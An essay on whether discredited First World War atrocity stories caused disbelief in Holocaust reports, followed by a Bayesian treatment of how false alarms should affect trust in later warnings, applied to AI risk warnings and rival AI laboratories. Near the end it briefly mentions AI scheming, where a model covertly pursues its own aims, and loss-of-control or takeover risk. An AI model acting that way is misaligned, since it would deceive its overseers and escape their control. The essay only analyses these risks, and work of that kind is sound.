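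The rise from 47 to 76 percent is hard to interpret because the two questions were so different. The first asked about the murder of two million Jews, and the second asked only about the murder of "many people", which is much easier to believe. The low guesses could mean that respondents had learned to divide every atrocity figure by ten, or that people who had never seen a figure picked one that already seemed very large. By May 1945, after newsreels and photographs from the liberated camps, 84 percent believed the atrocity reports, according to the headline of Gallup (1945), *84 Per Cent Believe the German Atrocity Stories Are True*.

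Some newspapers had been sure well before that. The Pittsburgh Press editorial *Extermination camps* (21 July 1944) said that "for many months, there has been little doubt" that the Nazis were running extermination camps in Upper Silesia, the region of Auschwitz.

Belief was higher still when the crimes were less extreme. In November 1938, two weeks after the pogrom known as Kristallnacht, Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of the Nazi treatment of Jews in Germany, and 94 percent disapproved, according to Greene and Newport. Hardly anyone seems to have dismissed the news as another Belgian baby story, although the exposures were more than six years more recent then than at the end of the war. Foreign reporters had seen the pogrom in the streets of German cities, so Americans had less to take on trust.

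### What Koestler blamed

Arthur Koestler does not claim in *On Disbelieving Atrocities* that the lies of the First World War had made audiences disbelieve true reports, though people who write about atrocity propaganda often cite him for it. The full text, which The Portal Wiki transcribes from a reading aloud, doesn't mention severed hands, corpse factories or the earlier war. Koestler says the "screamers" themselves are sometimes at fault, but he does not believe this to be "the core matter".

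He attributes the disbelief to the limits of human awareness. Belief has degrees, he argues, and he believes less strongly in Spartacus than in Lenin. Belief weakens with distance in space and time, and with the size of the event. He says a dog run over by a car upsets people more than three million Jews killed in Poland, because "statistics don't bleed". In his view, some facts are so extreme that people accept them only in words, as they accept that they will die. They watch a film about Nazi torture, sigh, perhaps cry, and fail to connect it with their everyday lives.

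Koestler had been lecturing to British troops for three years, and he noticed that he could convince them for an hour but that within a week they disbelieved him again. This fits his theory that people failed to imagine the atrocities better than it fits the premise that exposed stories from the First World War had made them distrustful. Soldiers who thought he was spreading similar lies should have doubted him from the start. In another essay in *The Yogi and the Commissar* (1945), he says that concentration camps were about as real to ordinary Britons as the Loch Ness monster, and that atrocity propaganda is "helpless against this healthy lack of imagination".

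One of Koestler's own anecdotes suggests that the exposed stories did contribute to disbelief. A well-known American journalist had told him about a recent survey in which nine out of ten Americans called the Nazi atrocities "all propaganda and lies". If people really used those words, they may have been thinking of the First World War. But the figure is hearsay, and it is three times the share who had called the killings a rumour in a Gallup poll a year earlier. Koestler was also not a neutral judge of whether propagandists had brought disbelief on themselves, because in the 1930s he had worked for Willi Münzenberg, the Communist International's propaganda chief in western Europe.

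His essay also shows how errors got into true reports. He wrote that the Germans were killing the Jews by hot steam, mass electrocution and live burial. The steam and electrocution were rumours about camps that few outsiders had seen and even fewer people had left. The Germans were in fact using gas and guns. As in Belgium in 1914, the public heard a true account of mass murder with false details mixed in. A careful reader in 1944 could have doubted those details without having heard of the corpse factory.

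### Disbelief without a charge of lying

In July 1943 Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish underground, met Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, at the Polish embassy in Washington. Karski described what he had seen in the Warsaw ghetto and in a transit camp, where, disguised as a guard, he had watched the guards force Jews into freight cars. By Karski's later account, Frankfurter replied that he was unable to believe him. When the ambassador protested that Karski had the authority of the Polish government behind him, Frankfurter said that being unable to believe Karski was different from calling him a liar, which he had not done.

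The account of this exchange comes from Karski's memory, and he told it many times over the years, so the wording may have become more polished. If it is roughly right, Frankfurter's doubt had little to do with credibility, because he considered Karski an honest eyewitness. Karski would not have been helped much if Allied propaganda from 1914 to 1918 had been honest.

The people in greatest danger were often just as slow to believe. Laqueur gives a chapter to the Jews of occupied Europe, many of whom heard about the killings but did not believe it. When escapees brought news of the gas vans at Chełmno to Warsaw in early 1942, many there thought such killings could not happen in a great European capital. They had no reason to be thinking of the atrocity stories in the Northcliffe newspapers. The First World War misled some of them in a different way, because older Jews in Poland remembered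 the German occupiers of 1915 to 1918 as orderly and, compared with the Russians, rather decent.

Like Frankfurter, these people had never known of such a crime. No modern state had set out to kill every member of a people across a continent and built installations for the purpose. The Saturday Evening Post puts the doubt of 1942 as a question: "How could a civilized nation actually murder millions?" Roger Allen, an official, was similarly puzzled when he wrote about the advantage of a gas chamber, because he was looking for an ordinary military reason and couldn't find one.

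American officials knew that they had to overcome disbelief. In November 1944 the War Refugee Board, the agency Roosevelt had set up that January to save victims of the Nazis, published the testimony of two young Slovak Jews who had escaped from Auschwitz. *War Refugee Board Releases Report on Extermination of Millions of Jews in Nazi Camps*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency dispatch, quotes the board's warning that "the minds of civilized people find it difficult to believe" such things. The board then assured readers that the government had evidence. But the report's estimate that the Germans had gassed 1,765,000 Jews at Birkenau in two years was too high. Historians now put all deaths at Auschwitz at about 1.1 million.

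### Prejudice, priorities and secrecy

Allen's and Cavendish-Bentinck's writings show that they distrusted Jewish and Polish sources. Both thought that people with a stake in the news were likely to exaggerate it. That is a sensible worry about any witness, but the victims of a crime are usually the ones who report it, and anyone who discards their evidence will miss most crimes. The Poles gave officials another reason to doubt them, because they were also lobbying the Allies about their borders and their future government.

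When the Red Army reached the Majdanek camp in July 1944, it found gas chambers and warehouses full of shoes. Alexander Werth, who was reporting from Russia for the BBC, sent a long account. He recalled that the BBC refused to use it because it thought the story was a Russian propaganda stunt. Earlier lies may well have contributed to this suspicion, but they were more likely Soviet lies than the exposed stories. Moscow had spent the previous year blaming the Germans for its own massacre at Katyn.

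Antisemitism made people less willing to believe Jews and, much more clearly, less willing to help them. In April 1938, according to Greene and Newport, 54 percent of Americans said the persecution of Jews in Europe was partly the Jews' own fault, and 11 percent said it was entirely their fault. JTA's *Considerable Prejudice Against Jews in America Disclosed by National Poll* (1945) reports that when the pollster Elmo Roper asked in 1943 which groups might harm the country unless curbed, 14 percent named the Jews. Fewer named the Germans, with whom the country was at war. When the War Refugee Board offered its Auschwitz report to *Yank*, the army's magazine, the staff objected that it was too Jewish, not that it was false, and asked for a less Jewish story.

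The polls after Kristallnacht show why inaction is poor evidence of disbelief. In the same week that 94 percent of Americans condemned the Nazi treatment of Jews, 72 percent opposed letting more Jewish exiles into the country. Two months later, 67 percent opposed a bill to admit refugee children. Most Americans believed the news but did not want the refugees. To explain the opposition, Greene and Newport point to unemployment, which had risen to 20 percent in 1938, and to the fear that newcomers would take jobs.

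American opinion on refugees had changed by April 1944, when Gallup found 70 percent in favour of giving people persecuted by the Nazis temporary refuge in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Why Did Gallup Omit Its Own Holocaust Poll?* attributes the change to the economic recovery and the turn of the war. The corpse factory story was just as discredited in 1944 as in 1938, so much of the earlier reluctance to admit refugees must have had other causes.

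Government officials put the war first. They called their policy "rescue through victory", meaning that little could be done for the Jews until Germany had lost. In *How America Abandoned the Jews in World War II*, a review of David Wyman's book *The Abandonment of the Jews* (1984), the historian Stephen Ambrose agrees with Wyman that almost nobody in Washington spent much time on the Holocaust. Proposals for rescue seldom reached Roosevelt.

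Disbelief and lack of interest were sometimes hard to tell apart. In August 1942 Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress representative in Geneva, sent word through American diplomats of a German plan to kill all the Jews under Nazi control. State Department officials decided not to pass his message on to Stephen Wise. They cited the fantastic nature of the allegation and their inability to help, a reason that officials who believed the report could also have given.

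Secrecy kept the best evidence from the public. The Germans hid the camps. In the summer of 1941 the British were reading German police messages that reported mass shootings in the Soviet Union, but they couldn't publish them without revealing that they had broken the codes. When Winston Churchill spoke in August 1941 of "a crime without a name", he did not mention that many of the victims were Jews. In Washington, aides to the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, discovered in 1943 that State Department officials had tried to stop information about the Holocaust from reaching the United States. Many of the Americans who told Gallup that the killings were a rumour had therefore seen only a few short items on inside pages, and some of them said so because they hadn't received the evidence rather than because they discounted it.

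### True reports that officials held back

The exposures of the 1920s could also have done harm by convincing officials that the public was sceptical, even if the public had not become more sceptical.

Britain's Ministry of Information, which handled wartime publicity at home, set a policy on horror stories in July 1941. Its planners wanted horror "used very sparingly", and only in stories about people who were indisputably innocent. They specifically excluded violent political opponents and Jews. One reason was that they expected the public to protect its peace of mind by assuming that concentration camp victims were probably a bad lot anyway. So the ministry expected disbelief, but attributed it to squeamishness and prejudice against Jews as well as to memories of the last war.

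In the United States, the link with the First World War was more direct. According to Wyman, Elmer Davis, the head of the Office of War Information, objected to the release of the Auschwitz report in November 1944. He and some of his staff feared that Americans would take it for the old kind of atrocity propaganda and stop trusting other information from the government. John Pehle, who ran the War Refugee Board, released it anyway, and newspapers across the country put it on their front pages. Davis seems to have misjudged the public, since three out of four Americans told Gallup that same month that they believed the Germans had murdered many people in the camps.

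Cavendish-Bentinck reasoned similarly when he warned that unproven stories would weaken the case against Germany. A government that publishes only what it can prove will be more credible in the long run, and the Allied publicists of 1917 should have followed that rule. But he and Davis applied it to true reports, at a time when the Germans were killing thousands of people a day.

This kind of restraint can add to the disbelief that prompted it. Officials expect to be disbelieved, so they say little. Newspapers then put the story on page ten, and readers conclude that it can't be very important or certain. Their doubt seems to confirm that the officials were right to be careful. The Jewish Virtual Library attributes a major part of the public's scepticism in early 1943 to the failure of American newspapers and radio to treat the genocide as a serious issue.

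Some officials may also have found the fear of disbelief convenient, since it was easier to write in a memo that the public wouldn't believe a report than to write that people might. The Foreign Office had a strong interest in avoiding pressure for rescue, because rescued Jews might want to go to Palestine and Britain feared Arab anger. After the declaration of December 1942, the trouble the Foreign Office faced came from people who believed the news and wanted something done.

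This route from false stories to silence carries over to AI more easily than the other. A laboratory or ministry could withhold evidence of misuse because its staff think people are tired of AI warnings, whether or not people really are.

### How much of the disbelief the old stories explain

Americans did not distrust all atrocity stories about equally, as would be expected if the exposures had left them with a general distrust of such stories. In June 1942, when the *New York Times* gave little prominence to the Bund's report, the Germans destroyed the Czech village of Lidice and shot its men. American newspapers put Lidice on their front pages, and a community in Illinois took the village's name. In December 1944 German troops shot about 80 American prisoners at Malmedy in Belgium, and PBS's *Disbelief of Atrocities* says every American soldier in Europe knew of it.

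The massacres at Lidice and Malmedy were easier to believe than the Holocaust for reasons unrelated to the exposed stories of 1917. German radio had announced the destruction of Lidice, and some of the prisoners at Malmedy had survived and told other soldiers about it. Both were also familiar kinds of crime, since anyone could picture an army taking revenge on a village or shooting men who had surrendered. Distrust was strongest when the news came from Jews, Poles or Russians, described something unheard of, or resembled one of the famous fabrications.

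The polls set an upper limit on the possible effect in the United States. In January 1943, 29 percent of Americans called the killing of two million Jews a rumour, and 24 percent had no opinion. Even if all of the 29 percent answered that way because of the corpse factory story, the old stories would have made fewer than a third of Americans reject the news outright, plus left an unknown part of the 24 percent undecided. The real number who rejected it for that reason must be a good deal lower, since the 29 percent also included antisemites, people who doubted the figure, people who had barely heard the news, and people who, like Frankfurter, just couldn't take it in. By November 1944 the share who rejected the camp stories had fallen to 12 percent, although nothing had happened to improve the reputation of First World War propaganda.

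The exposed stories probably explain less than half of the public's disbelief, perhaps much less, and a larger share of the caution among editors and officials. These were the people who had read Ponsonby and Lasswell or had worked in propaganda themselves, and who mentioned 1917 when they gave their reasons. They also decided what everybody else would hear. Even among them, the old stories mostly cast doubt on particular details, such as the soap and the gas chambers, rather than on the extermination itself. Laqueur and Lipstadt do not claim much more than this. Both name several causes of the disbelief, while shorter retellings mention only the First World War.

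People may also cite a reason that did not cause their disbelief. If Orwell was right that political predilection decides which atrocities people believe in, someone who disliked Jews or wanted no refugees could cite the story of the severed Belgian hands as an excuse. But such an excuse could still persuade others, and Cavendish-Bentinck's objection might have carried less weight in London and Washington if he had not been able to point to a notorious lie.

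Better evidence could still narrow the estimate. Gallup's interviewers recorded respondents' ages, and Americans over forty in January 1943 had been adults when Austen Chamberlain repudiated the corpse factory story in 1925. If the exposures caused much of the disbelief, people over forty should have said "rumor" noticeably more often than people in their twenties with similar schooling and politics, although younger people could have learned the same lesson from teachers and films. A historian could also count how many doubters mentioned the earlier war unprompted in wartime diaries and letters. Another test would be to compare Americans with people in Sweden or Switzerland, where the governments had never had to disown an atrocity campaign of their own. If Swedes in 1942 found the news from Poland as hard to believe as Americans did, the corpse factory story could explain very little of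 the disbelief.

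## How far a false alarm should lower belief in the next warning

Some of the doubt in 1942 would have been reasonable even in a fair-minded reader, because anyone whom a source has misled has reason to trust it less. Doubt becomes discounting only when belief falls further than the evidence justifies. To tell the two apart, we can estimate how far a false alarm should lower belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

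### Two false alarms, step by step

Suppose a listener is 80 percent sure that a source is careful rather than careless. Both kinds of source warn in 90 percent of dangerous cases, but a careful source also warns in 10 percent of harmless cases, and a careless one in 60 percent. Five percent of all cases are dangerous.

In this example, 50 of every 1,000 cases are dangerous and 950 are harmless. Either kind of source would warn about 45 of the 50 dangerous cases. In the harmless cases, a careful source would raise 95 false alarms and a careless one 570. A listener who is 80 percent sure the source is careful should therefore expect 190 false alarms (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 570), for a total of 235 warnings. Since 45 of those are real, a warning raises the chance of danger from 5 percent to 19 percent. The listener should still expect about four in five warnings to be false alarms.

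Now the source warns and nothing happens. The listener expected 190 false alarms, 76 of them (0.8 × 95) from a careful source, so the listener should now be 76/190, or 40 percent, sure that the source is careful. Repeating the calculation starting from 40 percent gives the remaining figures.

| False alarms so far | Belief that the source is careful | False alarms expected per 1,000 cases | Chance of danger after a new warning |
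|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 190 | 45/235 = 19% |
| One | 40% | 380 | 45/425 = 11% |
| Two | 10% | 523 | 45/568 = 8% |

After a false alarm, trust in the source collapses, while belief in the danger falls by a little more than half. Further false alarms hardly lower that belief. Even a listener certain that the source is careless should put the chance of danger at 7 percent after a warning, because a careless source still warns more often when the danger is real.

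Trust recovers when the source stays quiet and nothing happens. A careful source is silent in 90 percent of harmless cases and a careless one in 40 percent, so each correct silence multiplies the odds that the source is careful by 2.25. After one false alarm, a single correct silence raises the listener's trust from 40 to 60 percent, and a second raises it to 77 percent. After two false alarms, it takes five correct silences to get back above 80 percent. These silences restore trust only if the listener notices them. Someone who follows AI through the news will hear that a researcher raised an alarm about a new model, but will almost never hear that the same researcher examined three others and found nothing to worry about, so that listener's trust mostly goes down.

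In this example, a warning that comes true does not improve the source's reputation, because careful and careless sources warn equally often when there is danger.

Most of the loss of trust comes before anyone knows whether the warning was right. A careful source warns in only 14 percent of cases and a careless one in about 62 percent, so hearing a warning should cut the listener's trust from 80 to 48 percent. Learning that the case was harmless lowers it only a little further, to 40 percent. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses two Bayesian models of testimony in which an improbable claim makes its speaker seem less reliable. Someone who reports something unheard-of therefore loses some credibility even if they have never been wrong. Roger Allen may have distrusted the people who reported gas chambers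 partly for this reason, which would have applied even without the corpse factory story.

### When a warning is worth acting on

People can sensibly act on warnings they think are probably wrong. Suppose a precaution uses resources worth C and prevents a loss of L, and the chance of danger is p. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of p × L, so the precaution is worth taking whenever p is greater than C/L.

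If the loss is 100 times the cost of the precaution, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the warning is true exceeds 1 percent. The listener's estimate is 19 percent before any false alarms, 11 percent after one and 8 percent after two, so the listener should still respond to the next warning, and should do so even after twenty false alarms. If the loss is only 10 times the cost, the threshold rises to 10 percent. The listener's estimate is just above that after one false alarm and below it after two, so the listener should stop responding after the second.

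In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assign dollar values to the fable. Answering a shout takes six villagers an hour each, at $10 an hour, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so the ratio of cost to loss is 0.1. The boy should therefore have shouted whenever he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of a wolf, even though up to nine in ten shouts could then have been false. Roulston and Smith suspect that the villagers, who gave up after two or three shouts, hadn't worked this out. But the villagers may have reasoned correctly, because the calculation assumes that the boy's probabilities are reliable, and two false alarms are some evidence that they weren't. The listener in the example has the same ratio and is right to stay in bed the third time.

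Katja Grace defends frequent warnings by arguing that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a wasted run up the hill, up to 99 false alarms are worth putting up with to stop one attack. Her arithmetic is correct for a source whose warnings come true at least one time in a hundred. A source that is right one time in a hundred has a 37 percent chance of being wrong 99 times in a row. But listeners see only the run of failures, which would look the same if the warnings carried no information.

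Another objection, from one of Grace's commenters, is that the ratio may be 1 to 100 for the shepherd, who could lose his flock and only has to shout, but 1 to 10 for the neighbours, who have to do the running. The shepherd might then be right to give a twentieth false alarm and the neighbours right to ignore it. Nobody would come for the twenty-first, even if there was a wolf, though nobody had lied or been irrational. Many AI warnings are similar, since the researcher who tells hospitals to expect a cyberattack does not pay for their overtime. Grace's argument still holds when the loss would be so large, and would fall on so many people, that the neighbours' ratio is also 1 to 100 or better. Warnings of engineered pandemics might meet that condition, but warnings of deepfake scams probably don't.

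The conflict is easier to manage if the warner states a probability. A stated figure such as "8 percent" lets the shepherd and the neighbours each apply their own threshold, instead of the one the warner chose when deciding whether to shout "wolf". Roulston and Smith recommend that weather forecasters state probabilities. A commenter on *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* adds that if the boy shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5 percent, the villagers can reasonably treat him as people treat car alarms. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found that, in a laboratory game, false alarms reduced trust in flat recommendations more than in stated probabilities.

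People who can only warn or stay silent may be tempted to hold back some warnings to preserve their credibility. Roulston and Smith worked out when that helps. In their simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common, precautions cost almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the forecaster's threshold, so someone who warns only above 60 percent gets 60 percent of people to act. The best threshold is then 1/√3, or about 58 percent, which means staying silent about an even chance of disaster. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, used a similar threshold of 60 percent for early warnings of severe weather. But for rare events and audiences with little tolerance for false alarms, holding back reduced the expected cost by less than 5 percent. Such audiences respond only to near-certain warnings, and a forecaster of rare events can hardly ever give one.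 People who advise AI researchers to save their warnings are mostly talking about this kind of danger.

### A proven lie

Suppose the listener worries that the source may be a liar who warns in 60 percent of cases, whether or not there is danger. The listener again starts out 80 percent sure that the source is honest and careful. After a first warning, the chance of danger is 18 percent. If that warning simply turns out to be wrong, trust drops to 40 percent, as before, and the chance of danger after the next warning is about 9 percent.

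Then somebody finds the source's private letters, which show that he knew there was no danger when he gave the warning. A careful and honest source makes a mistake in one harmless case out of ten but never knowingly raises a false alarm, so the letters reduce the listener's trust to zero at once. After the next warning, the listener puts the chance of danger at 5 percent, the same as if the source had said nothing. With a threshold of 10 percent, one failed warning was already enough to stop the listener from acting if he suspected lying, whereas it took two if he suspected only carelessness. With a threshold of 1 percent, he should still take precautions even after reading the letters, but only because the danger justified them without any warning.

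A lie lowers belief in the next warning more than an error does, because good sources make errors but don't tell lies. A careless source is still somewhat more likely to give a warning when the danger is real, while a liar who warns only when he gains from it does so regardless of the danger. Belief also recovers more slowly after a lie, because the liar's silence may mean only that he had nothing to gain from a warning.

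*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) describes earlier psychological models that make the same distinction between a source's expertise, which determines whether its beliefs are accurate, and its trustworthiness, which determines whether it reports them. The paper adds bias, with the example of a politician who has defended one disastrous policy of his party after another. He will also praise a policy that worked, and in that case he will be right. A strongly biased source would say the same thing whatever the facts were, so it is sometimes right.

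British propagandists in 1917 were biased and would have accused Germany of atrocities whether or not there had been any. A reader who discovered this should have given their next accusation no weight and relied on other evidence. Many readers went further and decided that the atrocities were a myth. That would make sense only if the propagandists had been what Collins and colleagues call anti-reliable, meaning that their claims were evidence for the opposite. There was other evidence for the executions at Dinant, some of it German, and exposing the corpse factory story as false did not weaken it.

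Exaggeration falls somewhere between a lie and a mistake, and the shepherd has a motive for it because his ratio differs from his neighbours'. If he thinks the chance of a wolf is 8 percent and knows that they won't come for less than 10, he may say 20. A commenter on *Should we cry "wolf"?* objects that warners who do this are using words to get a response rather than to describe reality, and that listeners who notice may justifiably trust them less. The neighbours would then have to guess what he really thinks every time he gives a number, even when he is being honest.

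### Dangers that grow

The danger in the example has so far stayed at 5 percent, but some dangers increase with time. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 milligrams and again at 500, and the patient is fine both times. The patient, who now considers the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" should not count as a failed prediction.

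The same thing happens in the worked example if the share of dangerous cases doubles each time, from 5 to 10 to 20 percent. The first warning still means a 19 percent chance of danger. The second, after one false alarm, means 20 percent, and the third, after two, means 29 percent. By then the listener trusts the source far less than at the beginning but should be more afraid.

Alexander also shows that when a cautious warning doesn't come true, belief in it should fall only slightly. Suppose one theory puts the chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon at 2 percent for each new weapon the West sends Ukraine, and another puts it at zero. Someone who began undecided between them, and then saw three deliveries pass without a nuclear attack, should lower their belief in the first theory only from 50 percent to 48.5 percent.

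He is less lenient toward his counterexample, Penny Panic, who announces at every American election that a Republican victory will end democracy. That risk does not rise from one election to the next, so her listeners should assume a fixed chance and judge her against it. They should lose faith in her slowly if she puts the chance at 2 percent and quickly if she puts it at 98 percent. He admits making the opposite mistake in 2024, when he dismissed talk that President Biden had dementia because the same people had been wrong in 2020 and 2022, although the risk for a man of that age rises every year.

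The argument therefore depends on having some reason, apart from the warnings themselves, to think that the danger grows. Toxicology supplies one for drugs, since even water is poisonous in a large enough dose. For AI, Alexander says it would be surprising if the technology never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists. Evidence about hacking came soon afterward. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, recounts Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

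The argument that AI misuse will become more dangerous rests mostly on growing ability, because there have always been people willing to do harm with whatever tools they can get. For a loss-of-control warning to be right, a system able to act against human interests must also be disposed to do so, and it is less obvious that this disposition grows with ability. Years without a takeover are weak evidence about future systems however likely one thinks that disposition is, but someone who thinks it unlikely has less reason to expect the danger to rise.

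A person who overstated a danger also doesn't regain their reputation just because the danger grows. If the doctor had said at every dose that the patient would certainly die, the patient would have been right to stop listening to the doctor, but taking 1,000 milligrams would still have been a mistake.

### Distrust of a whole kind of claim

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and people ridiculed him. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares named the Lemoine effect after him. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that every alarm about AI is first raised "too early, by the most easily alarmed person", and that others correctly dismiss it. They say that when the technology improves and the concern becomes reasonable, it is hard to raise again because society has learned to regard it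 as silly.

This combines two mistakes. The first is the patient's mistake of treating a verdict on an early system as a verdict on all later ones. The second is holding one speaker's error against everyone who says something similar, though this can be reasonable to some extent. If several people base their warnings on the same flawed test, one person's false alarm is evidence about all of them. In the worked example, if a listener thinks there is an even chance that a new speaker shares the first one's methods, then after one false alarm the listener should be 60 percent sure that the new speaker is careful. If the new speaker then gives a warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at 14 percent. If the two speakers have nothing in common, the listener should put it at 19 percent, as if the first had never spoken.

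A false first alarm is an especially poor reason to doubt later ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves help explain. If the first alarm comes from the most easily alarmed person, its failure is very weak evidence about the judgment of the hundred colleagues who saw the same system and were not alarmed. A rational public would expect the first few alarms to be false and would hardly trust later speakers less because of them.

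It is less certain whether the public does otherwise. "All alarms" is a very strong claim to base on one engineer's case, and the aftermath of that case is mixed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes instructions from 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI told their models to treat AI consciousness as an open or debated question. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that the companies suppressed the models' claims instead of investigating them. But companies that found the subject laughable would presumably have told the models to deny being conscious.

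In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) describes a more complete case of the same thing, which he calls a reputation trap. After other laboratories failed to reproduce the cold fusion results announced in 1989, the subject became so disreputable that scientists who took it seriously risked their own standing. Price points out that a failure to replicate is only a provisional reason to reject a claim, and that later experiments should have interested scientists, but most would not look at them. In Bayesian terms, a listener who ignores new evidence has stopped updating, so later evidence cannot restore trust.

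Price worries about this because wrongly dismissing a warning of catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly dismissing a new source of energy. In 2012, when he was planning what became Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he remarked to the astronomer Martin Rees that some of its subjects seemed "a bit flakey". Rees replied that this was why the project was important, and they set out to use the university's reputation to give those subjects credibility. Price concedes that far more fringe ideas fail than succeed, so the suspicion he complains of is usually right. The problem is applying it as strongly to warnings of danger as to new sources of energy.

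### Warnings between rivals

Even without an earlier false alarm, listeners can doubt a warning if they know the speaker would gain from being believed. AI laboratories have this problem with one another. If one of them announces that the next generation of models is dangerous and that everyone should slow down, its competitors will wonder whether it is saying so because it has fallen behind.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, works this out for two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger and must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

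The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap, after the physics term for a system that stays in an old state after the conditions that produced it have changed. Both laboratories wait for too high a level of risk before acting, because whoever acts could lose its place in the race. Even compelling warnings then don't get them to act together. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the race has raised the threshold because a laboratory now loses more by taking precautions. A laboratory that would have stopped at a 1 percent risk may now stop only at 10 or 30 percent.

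The second result is that a rival will distrust a laboratory's evidence if it knows the laboratory can choose what to disclose to make the danger look more severe. If a laboratory ran ten tests and shared only the three that went badly, it would give a misleading impression even though all three results were accurate. According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. This is a problem because the most useful warnings concern dangers that only the leading laboratory has seen so far.

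A rival may speed up its own research even when it can verify a warning completely and believes it. In Ding's model, the rival infers that a laboratory able to discover such a danger has probably made progress, and may try to catch up. In Ding's numerical illustration, the rival accelerates after about 61 percent of public warnings. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they report only 18 percent of the dangers they find, compared with 28 percent for other laboratories. When Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the rival, the rival accelerates after only about 8 percent of public warnings.

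Ding also finds that voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall, as long as the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. With a large enough subsidy, warnings make an accident more likely. These results are about imaginary laboratories with invented payoffs, and real ones may care more about their reputations or less about the race. In the ICML model, rivals hold back because they suspect the warning, while in Ding's they believe it and do something dangerous, which a perfect record of honesty would not prevent.

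### Scoring the people who warn

Unlike the listener in the worked example, real listeners don't know exactly how often careful and careless sources raise false alarms. Grace proposes scored track records so that they can find out. Predictions are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

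If one of twenty warnings comes true, a forecaster who gave each a 60 percent chance gets an average Brier score of 0.35, where lower is better. One who gave each the correct probability, 5 percent, gets 0.0475. The score therefore quickly reveals an alarmist. But someone who said every time that there was no danger gets 0.05, which is hardly worse than the score for 5 percent. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would give that person an infinite penalty, but only after the one event had happened.

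Rarer events make this much harder. A scorer would need about 330 warnings in a row without a disaster to reach odds of 20 to 1 that each warning carried a 0.1 percent chance of disaster rather than a 1 percent chance. Nobody has issued 330 separate, dated warnings of an AI catastrophe, and if the chance were 1 percent, a disaster would more likely than not happen before the count reached 330.

A public that checks forecasts only after a catastrophe will honour whoever always predicts one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to compare an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who adds a large constant to the ideal forecast. The extremist's average error was about four times as large over all cases (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the most extreme 5 percent of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). Judging forecasts this way may also lead people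 to punish forecasters who don't exaggerate the danger. After an earthquake killed 309 people at L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and they were not acquitted until 2015.

The remedy is to decide in advance which forecasts will count and to score all of them, including those after which nothing happened. For AI this would favour smaller and more frequent predictions, such as how many cases of AI-assisted fraud the police will record next year or whether a new model will pass a given hacking test. Someone who did well on fifty of these would deserve more trust on larger matters, though the record would be only indirect evidence, since a person can be good at predicting fraud and know nothing about pandemics.

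Simple scoring also penalizes a warner whose warning prevents an attack by leading people to fix a weakness. A conditional forecast, such as a 30 percent chance of a break-in if the hospital does not update its software, avoids this. The scorer leaves out hospitals that updated, so the warner's score neither falls nor rises when people listen.

When a warner has no usable track record, listeners can still judge the warning on its evidence. The ICML paper includes a simplified procedure for scoring early warnings. It is based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Judging evidence takes more expertise than counting a speaker's past mistakes, so most of the public will have to leave it to someone else and decide whether to trust that person.

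## What studies of false alarms have found

### In the laboratory

Researchers can test the second premise, that a failed warning lowers belief in later ones, by giving people false alarms and observing how they react to further warnings. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the best-known experiments of this kind and described them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would soon receive a painful electric shock, let them wait, called it off, and later threatened them again. He measured their fear by bodily signs such as heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance, and found that it was generally weaker the second time. In further experiments he varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and what volunteers could do to protect themselves. He also tested whether explaining a false alarm would restore the warning's credibility.

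Less fear does not necessarily mean less belief. A volunteer whose heart beats more slowly before the second threatened shock than before the first may doubt that the shock is coming, or may just have got used to the chair and the wires. Doubt would also be reasonable, since the same experimenter has just cancelled a shock.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured action instead of fear. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. Most students answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If emergencies are much worse than interruptions, this is a mistake, and students should answer every alarm. When 25 of 100 alarms are real, a student who can't tell them apart and answers a random 25 will deal with about six emergencies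 and miss nineteen. Answering less reliable alarms less often is discounting in the strict sense, although the students knew that nobody would get hurt if they ignored an alarm.

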